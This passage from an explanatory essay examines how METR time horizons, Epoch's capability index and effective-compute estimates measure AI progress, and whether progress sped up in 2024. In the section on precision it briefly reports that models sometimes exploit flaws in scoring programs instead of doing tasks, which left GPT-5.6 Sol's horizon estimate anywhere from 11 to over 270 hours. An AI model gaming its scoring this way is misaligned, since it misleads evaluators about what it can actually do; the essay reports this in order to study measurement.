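A factor that varies with the length of the task changes the ratios as well. Suppose maintainers are 5 times as fast on 10-minute tasks and 18 times as fast on 100-minute tasks. The two horizons become 2 and 5.6 minutes, and the ratio falls from 10 to 2.8. More generally, if another group of people needs time c × t^k for a task that takes METR's contractors time t, a ratio r between two horizons becomes r^k, and the slope becomes β/k. The ratio of odds stays the same:

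(r^k)^(β/k) = r^β

So whether one model's horizon is ten times the other's depends on which of the two groups METR times, but the models' relative odds of success do not.

Kwa argues that errors of this kind hardly affect the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. Suppose METR has overestimated the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between. A measured ratio of 10 should then be 7.6, and a doubling time of 7 months should be about 8. But if the whole error lies in the long tasks that nobody has timed, it affects the newest models much more. Such an error could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025, a point Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

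### Comparing models with the human success curve

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people, but defines a model's horizon by a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%. People fail at long tasks too, so a model that succeeds at 40% of very long tasks may already do better than the people METR hired. Some readers of METR's data have therefore proposed fitting success curves for both the model and people, and defining the horizon as the task length at which the two curves cross. Up to that length, the model would be more reliable than people.

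If people have a 50% horizon of H and a slope of β_H, the two curves cross at

t* = h × (h/H)^(β_H/(β − β_H))

The exponent's denominator contains the difference between the slopes, so the result becomes very large when the slopes are nearly equal. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 200 minutes, and people have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.50.

| Model's slope | Length at which the curves cross |
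|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11 hours |
| 0.60 | 107 hours |
| 0.55 | 142 days |
| 0.51 | 428 billion years |

The model's 50% horizon is the same in every row. At a slope of exactly 0.50 the curves never cross, because the model has twice the human horizon and better odds of success at every task length.

One calculation of this kind gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Its author warned against taking the figure literally. The same method gives 36 minutes if better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. It is sensible to ask where a model stops being more reliable than people, but the ratio between two such crossing points mostly reflects small errors in the slopes of the curves. When the curves are nearly parallel, reporting the success rates of both the model and people at a few task lengths, such as one hour and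 eight hours, is more informative.

### How precise the horizons are

METR published a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he does not know whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Solving one or two more of them could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

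In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the horizons depend on the analysis, focusing on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. METR had just corrected an error in its method that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a quarter.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 h |
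| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks, with the correction for human times | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks surprisingly shorten the horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When Opus 4.6 fails a few of them, the fitted curve has to be shallower, which also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The choice among reasonable curves changes the result by a factor of about 1.5, and METR considers the choice of tasks even more important.

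Errors that affect all models alike partly cancel in a ratio. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model gets a longer horizon. Kwa therefore considers comparisons between models somewhat more certain than the individual values. But some errors affect only one model. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by less than 10%. The reduction came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Opus 4.6 has about 2.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5 on all tasks, but probably about 1.5 times on the private ones.

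Cheating can cause even larger differences. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's staff review suspicious attempts and rescore them. In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating. These estimates range from slightly less than Opus 4.6's 12 hours to more than 20 times as long.

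Horizons also depend on the kind of work and the test conditions. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks to measure how well models do without writing out their reasoning first. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes.

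The tasks are now too short to measure the most capable models reliably. None of the 228 takes longer than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

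### From horizon to capability

If capability were proportional to the horizon, a model with ten times the horizon would be ten times as capable. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would also be a larger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. After METR's correction, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so the step between them is 426 minutes, compared with 293 from zero to Opus 4.5.

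The same thing happens with every steady exponential, since each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. The result is therefore not peculiar to Opus 4.6, whose horizon depends heavily on a few tasks. On METR's original tasks, the step from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, from 114 to 289 minutes, was also larger than all the growth before it. Adding a constant to capability or changing its unit would not change the relative size of the steps. Anyone who finds the conclusion absurd has to give up the assumption that capability is proportional to the horizon.

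Success rates differ much less between models than time horizons do. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Opus 4.5 had solved about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and OpenAI's o3 about 66%. Their horizons were 289, 138 and 94 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore about three times o3's, but few employers would call a programmer who solved 75% of the tasks three times as good as one who solved 66%.

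A METR employee, speaking for himself in the same discussion, explained how small gains in score become large ratios between time horizons. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length, and models' scores have risen at a roughly steady rate, so every gain of a few percentage points takes a model past another doubling in task length. He showed that fitting a different curve from METR's still gives exponential growth. An advantage of the horizon over the percentage score is that it depends less on the mix of tasks. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks, every model's score would change, but its horizon should stay about the same, as long as the curve fits well.

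The exponential growth might still come from how people work. Suppose the time a person needs is

t = e^(d − s)

where d is the difficulty of the task and s is the person's skill. Each equal step in difficulty then multiplies the time by the same factor, and a less skilled person takes a constant multiple of a more skilled person's time. An experienced crossword solver might finish an easy puzzle in 5 minutes and a hard one in an hour, while a beginner needs 20 minutes and 4 hours. The hard puzzle takes both of them 12 times as long, but it would be odd to call it 12 times as difficult.

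If a model of capability C has an even chance on tasks of difficulty C, its horizon is e^(C − s), and

log h = C − s

Capability then rises by the same amount each time the horizon is multiplied by the same factor. A tenfold increase in the horizon adds 2.3 units of capability, whether the horizon grows from 1 minute to 10 minutes or from 1 hour to 10 hours. It does not make the model ten times as capable, because the zero of C is again arbitrary.

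Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use a formula like this. It also fits METR's data, since people's times on the same task vary by factors rather than by fixed numbers of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, then stretched and shifted these values to compare them with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two sets were almost identical, a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons gave. METR's published values may therefore measure a general ability at such tasks more accurately than they measure a number of minutes.

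This doesn't prove that the logarithm is the right scale. As with C and e^C on Epoch's index, d and e^d fit the human times equally well, and on the e^d scale a task that takes ten times as long is ten times as difficult. Time has one advantage over index points in that employers pay for work by the hour. They can put a price on a model's ability to take over jobs ten times as long, even if nobody can say how much more capable the model is.

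Kwa defends the method by arguing that the most important results of the 2025 paper were the long-run slope, one doubling every six to seven months, and the date around 2030 at which a straight extrapolation reaches a month of human work. Growth since 2024 has been faster. He says it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the slope would be similar. This is convincing for the growth of the horizon, since even large errors in single values are small compared with growth over several orders of magnitude. But his defence does not address whether capability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm, and the slope cannot settle this because it is the same in both cases.

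The slope may not carry over to other work. All the tasks in the original set are scored automatically, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment. But success rose at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, which suggests that the ratios might carry over even where the values do not. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with data from inside OpenAI. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. But four months is a short period, and success at real work is harder to define than success on a test. METR's November update also found weaknesses where judgment matters. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed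 by AI models were useful.

Even within software, Kwa warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Opus 4.5's original horizon was nearly five hours, but with that horizon and the model's slope, METR's formula gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds. That result is an extrapolation, since METR has too few tasks to measure such high success rates, but it shows that the five-hour figure is a poor guide to work that has to be reliable.

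Kwa's other reason is that a better model's remaining failures tend to be harder to fix. Suppose a programmer has to step in ten times during a project and spends six minutes on each problem. With a new model that has twice the horizon, there are only five problems, but they are more complicated and take twelve minutes each, so the programmer still spends an hour on them.

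## Did AI progress speed up in 2024? How the choice of scale shapes the curve

On ordinary axes, the best score on Epoch's index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, while METR's time horizons have curved steeply upward. The two charts show mostly the same models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives index values alongside METR's original results.

| Model | Release | Epoch's index | 50% time horizon | Doublings of the horizon since GPT-4 |
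|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 5.4 min | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 19 min | 1.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 39 min | 2.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 91 min | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 137 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 289 min | 5.8 |

Measured in minutes, the step from o3 to Opus 4.5 is more than twice as large as all the growth up to o3. On the index, it is 3 points out of 24. The last column, which counts doublings, matches the index much better than the minutes do. The match is rough, partly because Epoch and METR sometimes tested a model at different reasoning settings.

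Ho and colleagues turned this resemblance into a formula. They fitted a straight line between the raw capability values, C, and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that have both and keeping the rest as a check. The result, in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85, which means that the line accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithms. The results of single benchmarks usually predict horizons less well. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62.

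Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 raw units apart, so the formula predicts that GPT-5's horizon is e^(3.69 × 0.84), or 22 times, as long. Epoch AI's rule of thumb from the launch of the index is that 5 points roughly double the horizon, so the 20-point gap between the two models implies four doublings, or a factor of 16. METR measured a factor of 7.4. The formula's prediction is too short for Claude (8 minutes instead of 19) and too long for GPT-5 (181 minutes instead of 137), so the two errors multiply in the ratio. A line can fit well across models whose horizons differ by a factor of 25 or more and still be wrong by a factor of three for one pair.

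If the formula holds on average, the index behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so the same progress appears as a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential curve on a chart of the horizon. The best models gain 0.55 raw units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, or doubles it about every four months.

### What survives a change of axis

Suppose the best model gains 10 index points every year. The table shows the horizon and expected benchmark score for each index value. The horizons start at 10 minutes and follow the 5-point rule, and the benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1.

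| Year | Index | Horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 10 min | 50% |
| 1 | 140 | 40 min | 73% |
| 2 | 150 | 160 min | 88% |
| 3 | 160 | 640 min | 95% |

The same models, in the same order, show steady progress on the index, accelerating progress in minutes and slowing progress in percentage points. We can straighten any rising curve by changing the scale. In the extreme case, we could score each record-setting model by its release date, and progress would always be one year per year.

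To claim that progress sped up is to compare the slope, or gain per year, before some date with the slope after it. If every value y becomes ay + b, b cancels out and both slopes are multiplied by a, so their ratio stays the same. The comparison therefore requires an interval scale but not a true zero. Epoch AI relies on this when it calls absolute slopes on its index meaningless but treats changes in slope as signs of faster or slower progress.

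Ho and colleagues found slopes of 0.352 raw units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it. On the public scale, these are about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year, so the later slope is still about 1.95 times the earlier one. A nonlinear change of scale alters this ratio. Suppose the raw score C was 1.7 at the break, and compare the two years before it with the two years after. If we measure capability by e^C, average progress is 5.9 times as fast after the break. If we use the logarithm of C, it is only 1.1 times as fast.

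A sudden change in slope is harder to remove by rescaling the capability axis than a gradual one. Capability is the same just before and just after the break, so a smooth rescaling multiplies both slopes at that point by the same factor, and the corner remains. Only a rescaling with a corner at that same level of capability could create or remove it. A sharp break is therefore better evidence of acceleration than a curve that bends upwards gradually. But the later analysis by Epoch AI has only 17 record-setting models, too few to tell a corner from a gentle bend with confidence.

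### How strong is the evidence for a break?

Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the best index values from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the index rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The ratio of the two rates is 1.85 (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.1), which Epoch rounds to a 90% acceleration in its headline. When Epoch resampled the data, the two lines scored better than a single line 90% of the time on the Akaike criterion and about 80% of the time on a stricter one. Epoch did not compare them with smooth exponential growth.

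METR's time horizons also grew faster. METR originally estimated that they doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the newer figure at about 3.5 months, midway between two recent trends of three and four months. The horizon used to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year and now grows by a factor of about 10. The yearly growth factor has therefore roughly tripled, while the number of doublings per year has doubled.

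| Data | Date of the break | Speed after, divided by speed before |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models since 2023 | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, with older models | Mid-2024 | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, index | April 2024 | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, METR's horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| *METR Time Horizons*, from 7 to 3.5 months | 2024 | 2.0 |

This table measures speed for horizons in doublings per year. All five ratios are above 1, but the rows share most of their data, so they are not five separate confirmations.

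Ho and colleagues also tested how often their method finds an acceleration that did not happen. They simulated models and benchmarks with a known trend, fitted two joined lines, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least about twice as steep as the first. With moderate noise, the method detected a real twofold acceleration within two to three months. When there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Their summary of the paper on Epoch's website gives the detection time but not the rate of false detections.

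The measured ratio of 1.95 falls just short of the alarm threshold. Even if the ratio had crossed it and the method never missed a real acceleration, the alarm would have multiplied the odds of a real acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

Progress may also have returned to an earlier pace in 2024 after a pause, rather than sped up to a new one. In Epoch's list of models, the best index value rose from 104.0 to 125.8 between DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 17 points a year. It rose only 1.5 points in the next 13 months, to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose another 27 points by Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, again about 17 points a year. The slow trend before the break therefore averages a fast rise and a year of almost no change.

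The early values are too uncertain to settle this, since the interval for Gopher runs from 82 to 110. The pause is more certain because it depends mainly on the order of the models. In Epoch's list, no model beat GPT-4 for almost a year. In METR's results, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 did, with a horizon of 8.6 minutes, but no model beat that version until Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

The index has since kept rising at about the faster rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. At 15.5 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's 154, the index would have reached about 167 that month.

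### Did the tests change instead?

Both series might have bent upwards in 2024 because the tests changed. Around that time, benchmark makers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, are especially good at these skills. If the newer tests separate these models more sharply than the older tests separated earlier models, the scale itself would change around 2024, and steady progress could look faster from then on.

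A benchmark's slope measures how sharply expected scores rise as a model's index score increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, and the coding benchmark WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI but about 35 more on WeirdML. The index formula corrects for this difference if its slopes are correct and all benchmarks follow curves of the same shape.

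Benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The fit behind the 2024 estimates penalized large values, and without that penalty the newer benchmarks are about twice as steep. Suppose their slope is really 2 but the fit gives 1.5. A rise in score from 50% to 88% is then one unit of capability, but it comes out as 1.33 in the fit. Dividing the measured acceleration of 1.95 by 1.33 would leave about 1.5. This is only an illustration, because the real fit adjusts all its values together. A benchmark can also be steep for the harmless reason that its questions are all about equally hard, so the steeper slopes are consistent with the objection but don't prove it.

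METR's tasks have a similar division. The shortest quarter are mostly single steps that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer jobs from a separate collection. A long job contains many steps, so small improvements in each one compound. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its odds of success on a single step roughly double. On a job of 20 steps, its success rate rises from 12% to 36%, which quadruples its odds. The longer tasks therefore separate models more sharply, and steady improvement would look faster once models had moved on to them.

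The timing fits less well. Models would cross this seam at an average score of about 25%, but in Epoch's copy of METR's results, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 21% and GPT-4 scored 36% in March 2023, more than a year before the October 2024 break in the horizons. Unless those averages weight the tasks differently, the seam alone cannot explain that break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks the result on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier models and compared how well each predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. On the first three measures, two lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.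 On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

A jump may also explain why the joined lines bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Two lines that have to meet cannot reproduce a jump, so the fit starts the steeper line early.

These cross-checks only partly answer the objection. Only one of the main mathematics benchmarks in the third measure, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer ones. That index therefore joins tests with different slopes, as the main one does, and METR's horizons have a similar join of their own. The lack of a break on WeirdML fits the objection, because WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope. But Epoch offers two other explanations. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, and recent training has not focused on that set-up.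 WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

Another possibility is that progress sped up only in some fields. The three measures that show a break concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error on a large scale. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. *METR Time Horizons* treats the break in Epoch's index as a sanity check on METR's trend, but the check is weak if both measures favour the same skills.

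To separate these explanations, researchers could give models from 2022 to 2026 the same tasks under the same conditions. The set would need tasks easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest, including some outside programming and mathematics. Researchers could first estimate capability using only the tasks that existed before 2024, then add newer tasks at different levels of difficulty to change the point where they take over from the older ones. A break caused by the models would stay at the same date, while one caused by the tests would disappear from the first estimate or move with that point in the later ones. Epoch says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models.

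### Which curve do the horizons follow?

The shape of the curve would still be in dispute even if everyone measured progress by the logarithm of the horizon. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the newer version of METR's results with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It compares four assumptions about how ability grows over time. A straight line means a constant doubling time, estimated at 4.3 months. A quadratic curve means a shrinking doubling time, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit the existing results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

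| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The figure of 125 years of human work comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding. The analysis also included a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from its starting assumption, so the data contain almost no information about it.

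Someone, apparently a METR researcher, replied that METR has data going back to 2019 and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period well. The author then added the older models. The four curves still predicted the results about equally well, but the longer series had a visible corner that no single smooth curve followed closely, and the analysis did not include two joined lines. Epoch reached a similar conclusion with its eight curves. On each of the three accelerating measures, several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well as the best fit, so Epoch does not give a precise growth rate.

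The shape of the curve also depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that 80% horizons barely rose after GPT-4, grew rapidly until o3 and then returned to roughly their earlier pace, while 50% horizons showed no such slowdown. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope β, so both would double at the same rate if β stayed constant. If they grow at different rates, the newest models' success rates must fall more gradually as tasks get longer.

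Future results could rule out some of the curves. The 95% range for reaching a one-month horizon is March 2028 to May 2029 on the straight line, which assumes steady doubling, and March 2027 to October 2028 on the quadratic curve. Reaching it in 2027 would count against the straight line, and not reaching it by the end of 2028 would count against the quadratic curve. The real ranges are wider because the analysis treats METR's human completion times as exact.

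METR would also need tasks that take people about a month, and would need to time people doing them. The much longer tasks it added in November 2026 help. But they may separate models more or less sharply than the old tasks do, which would introduce a new inconsistency in the scale just where the curves begin to diverge.

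## Effective compute: capability as an equivalent amount of training

A language model's training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used to train it, counted in floating-point operations. This count has a true zero, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations is ten times as large as one of 10²⁵. Forecasters who want to use ratios therefore often start from compute rather than test scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would be roughly 3,000 times as large by 2030.

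Compute alone understates progress, because developers also find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for both trends by measuring the training compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to reach the same capability. A company that learns to get the same results from a third of the operations triples its effective compute on the same hardware. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares such gains to owning more hardware. It multiplies three yearly growth factors, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, where the 3 represents better algorithms. The product is 11.25, rounded down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year.

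### From capability to operations

Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute with

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's capability on the raw scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute. The constant b represents the quality of the training recipe, so a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

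To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but shared a recipe. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so comparing them with older ones would overstate the effect of compute. Three of Meta's model families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, met the condition, with four models in each. The average slope within these families was k = 0.168. Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.39 units of capability, or about 9 points on the public index.

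If b stays fixed at the reference recipe's value, the ratio between two models' effective compute is

F₁/F₂ = e^((C₁ − C₂)/k)

This ratio passes the test of meaningfulness, unlike ratios of index values, because it stays the same when the zero or unit of the index changes. Moving the zero leaves C₁ − C₂ unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies C₁ − C₂ and k by the same factor.

In principle, even an ordinal scale would be enough to measure effective compute. If the reference family had a model at every level of compute, we could find the one that performs as well as GPT-5 and use its training compute. But no LLaMA model performs that well, so we have to extend the line beyond the data. The result then depends on capability continuing to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

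### 150 times the compute, or 67, or 1,100

GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and e^(0.84/0.168) is about 150, so the average LLaMA recipe would need about 150 times as many operations to reach GPT-5's capability as to reach Claude's. This is not the ratio between the operations OpenAI and Anthropic used. If both companies had used the same number, the factor of 150 would come entirely from a better recipe.

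| Reference family | k | GPT-5's effective compute divided by Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 67 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 106 |
| Average of the three LLaMA families | 0.168 | 150 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 270 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 1,100 |

The choice of reference family changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. They left Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family out of the main analysis because it includes distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of other models. Rounding also affects the answer. A slope published as 0.12 could be anything from 0.115 to 0.125, which puts the last ratio between about 830 and 1,490.

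Switching to another reference family raises every ratio to the same power. From LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1, that power is 0.20/0.12, or 1.67, so the ratio between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from 67 to 1,100, or from 1.8 to 3.0 orders of magnitude. METR's time horizons behave in the same way when a different group of people sets the task times. The relative size of two steps, measured in orders of magnitude, stays the same, as on any interval scale. But a claim about the number of orders of magnitude between two models is incomplete without the name of the reference family.

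In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the idea of measuring other models against one family. They wanted to put models from many developers on one chart, although some developers use compute more efficiently than others. For each model, they estimated how many training operations a Llama 2 model would need to match it, and labelled the axis in Llama 2 operations.

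*Sloth* (2024) points out that this approach assumes that model size and the amount of training data affect capability only through total compute. Total compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens uses as much compute as one with 100 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, but the two may not be equally capable.

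### How fast do the recipes improve?

Ho and colleagues also used the equation to measure progress in algorithms. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Their summary for general readers gives only this figure, but the paper gives a range of 1 to 50, which is wide mostly because k is so uncertain. Other methods in the paper give different estimates.

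| Method | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models, k from the LLaMA families | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Models with the best recipes, k from the LLaMA families | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Most capable models, k from all models with known compute | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Direct matches between models of similar capability | 10 | 2 to 400 |

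Direct matching is easily distorted when two models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Naively extrapolated over a year, that would be a 244-million-fold (5¹²) gain in compute efficiency.

Other estimates differ just as widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a yearly factor of 2.8. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites yearly factors from 3 to 60. Over three years, the compute needed to train a model with a given dangerous capability would fall by a factor of 27 at the lower rate and 216,000 at the higher one. A government that restricts training runs above a certain size would have to lower its limit much faster at the higher rate.

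The disagreement also matters for forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI systems keeps accelerating without more hardware or people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulates such an explosion, with a central estimate that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. That figure mainly concerns the compute needed to run models rather than to train them. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where efficiency grew slowest (the bottom fifth) and in 85% of those where it grew fastest (the top fifth).

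### Gains that depend on scale

Ho and colleagues assume in all their estimates that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. An improvement that halves the compute needed for a small model would also halve it for one 10,000 times as large. In the equation, such improvements change b but not k. They say they have too little data to test this assumption.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested it with small language models. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. By contrast, the compute needed by Transformers with and without several later improvements differed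 by about the same factor at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360 times over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes depend on the size of the training run. For small runs, the total gain was less than 100 times.

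When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that save compute by using only some of their parameters for each word. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers of the same scale, their efficiency is always about twice as high, so it doesn't grow. The 63% growth can continue without any new inventions, as long as developers keep training larger models.

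These results rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters. LSTMs may also look worse than they are because researchers have spent less effort on scaling them up. The experiments give further reason to doubt that growth factors can be multiplied. When Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefits of individual changes separately, the product of those benefits was 21.7 at the modest accuracy level, but the changes together gave only the 7.9 mentioned above. Multiplying a yearly factor for algorithms by one for hardware assumes that the two are independent, which is wrong if much of the gain from algorithms appears only at larger scales.

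### Is ten times the compute ten times the capability?

Effective compute measures what goes into a model. Few listeners would call a pianist ten times as good after 10,000 hours of practice as she was after 1,000. If Ho and colleagues' equation is right, models improve like this too, with every tenfold increase in compute adding the same 0.39 units. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, similarly wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it".

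The equation alone can't establish this because, as with the index, replacing C with e^C or e^(C/k) changes no predicted score.

| Measure of capability | Effect of ten times the compute | GPT-5 compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| C | Adds 0.39 | 0.84 higher |
| e^C | Multiplies by 1.47 | 2.3 times as high |
| e^(C/k) | Multiplies by 10 | 150 times as high |

If capability is measured in effective compute, ten times the effective compute is ten times the capability by definition. The claim that intelligence is the logarithm of compute therefore combines an observation with a choice of scale. The observation is that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so steady movement along the curve takes exponentially growing compute, which matters to anyone paying for it. The choice is to treat equal movements along the curve as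 equal gains in intelligence.

Ten times the compute could also run ten copies of the same model. Tadepalli argues that copies cannot always replace a better model. Standard models of research treat effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount it gets done per unit of compute. More copies speed up the tasks AI can already do, but people still have to do the rest.

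### IQ points as orders of magnitude

A bolder version of the logarithmic claim converts effective compute into IQ points. Success rates rise from 10% to 90% over about one order of magnitude of effective compute for AI models on a typical benchmark, and over about 50 IQ points for people on a typical IQ question. If these two ranges are equivalent, ten times the effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points. An AI with an IQ of 1,000 would then need 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute than one with an IQ of 100.

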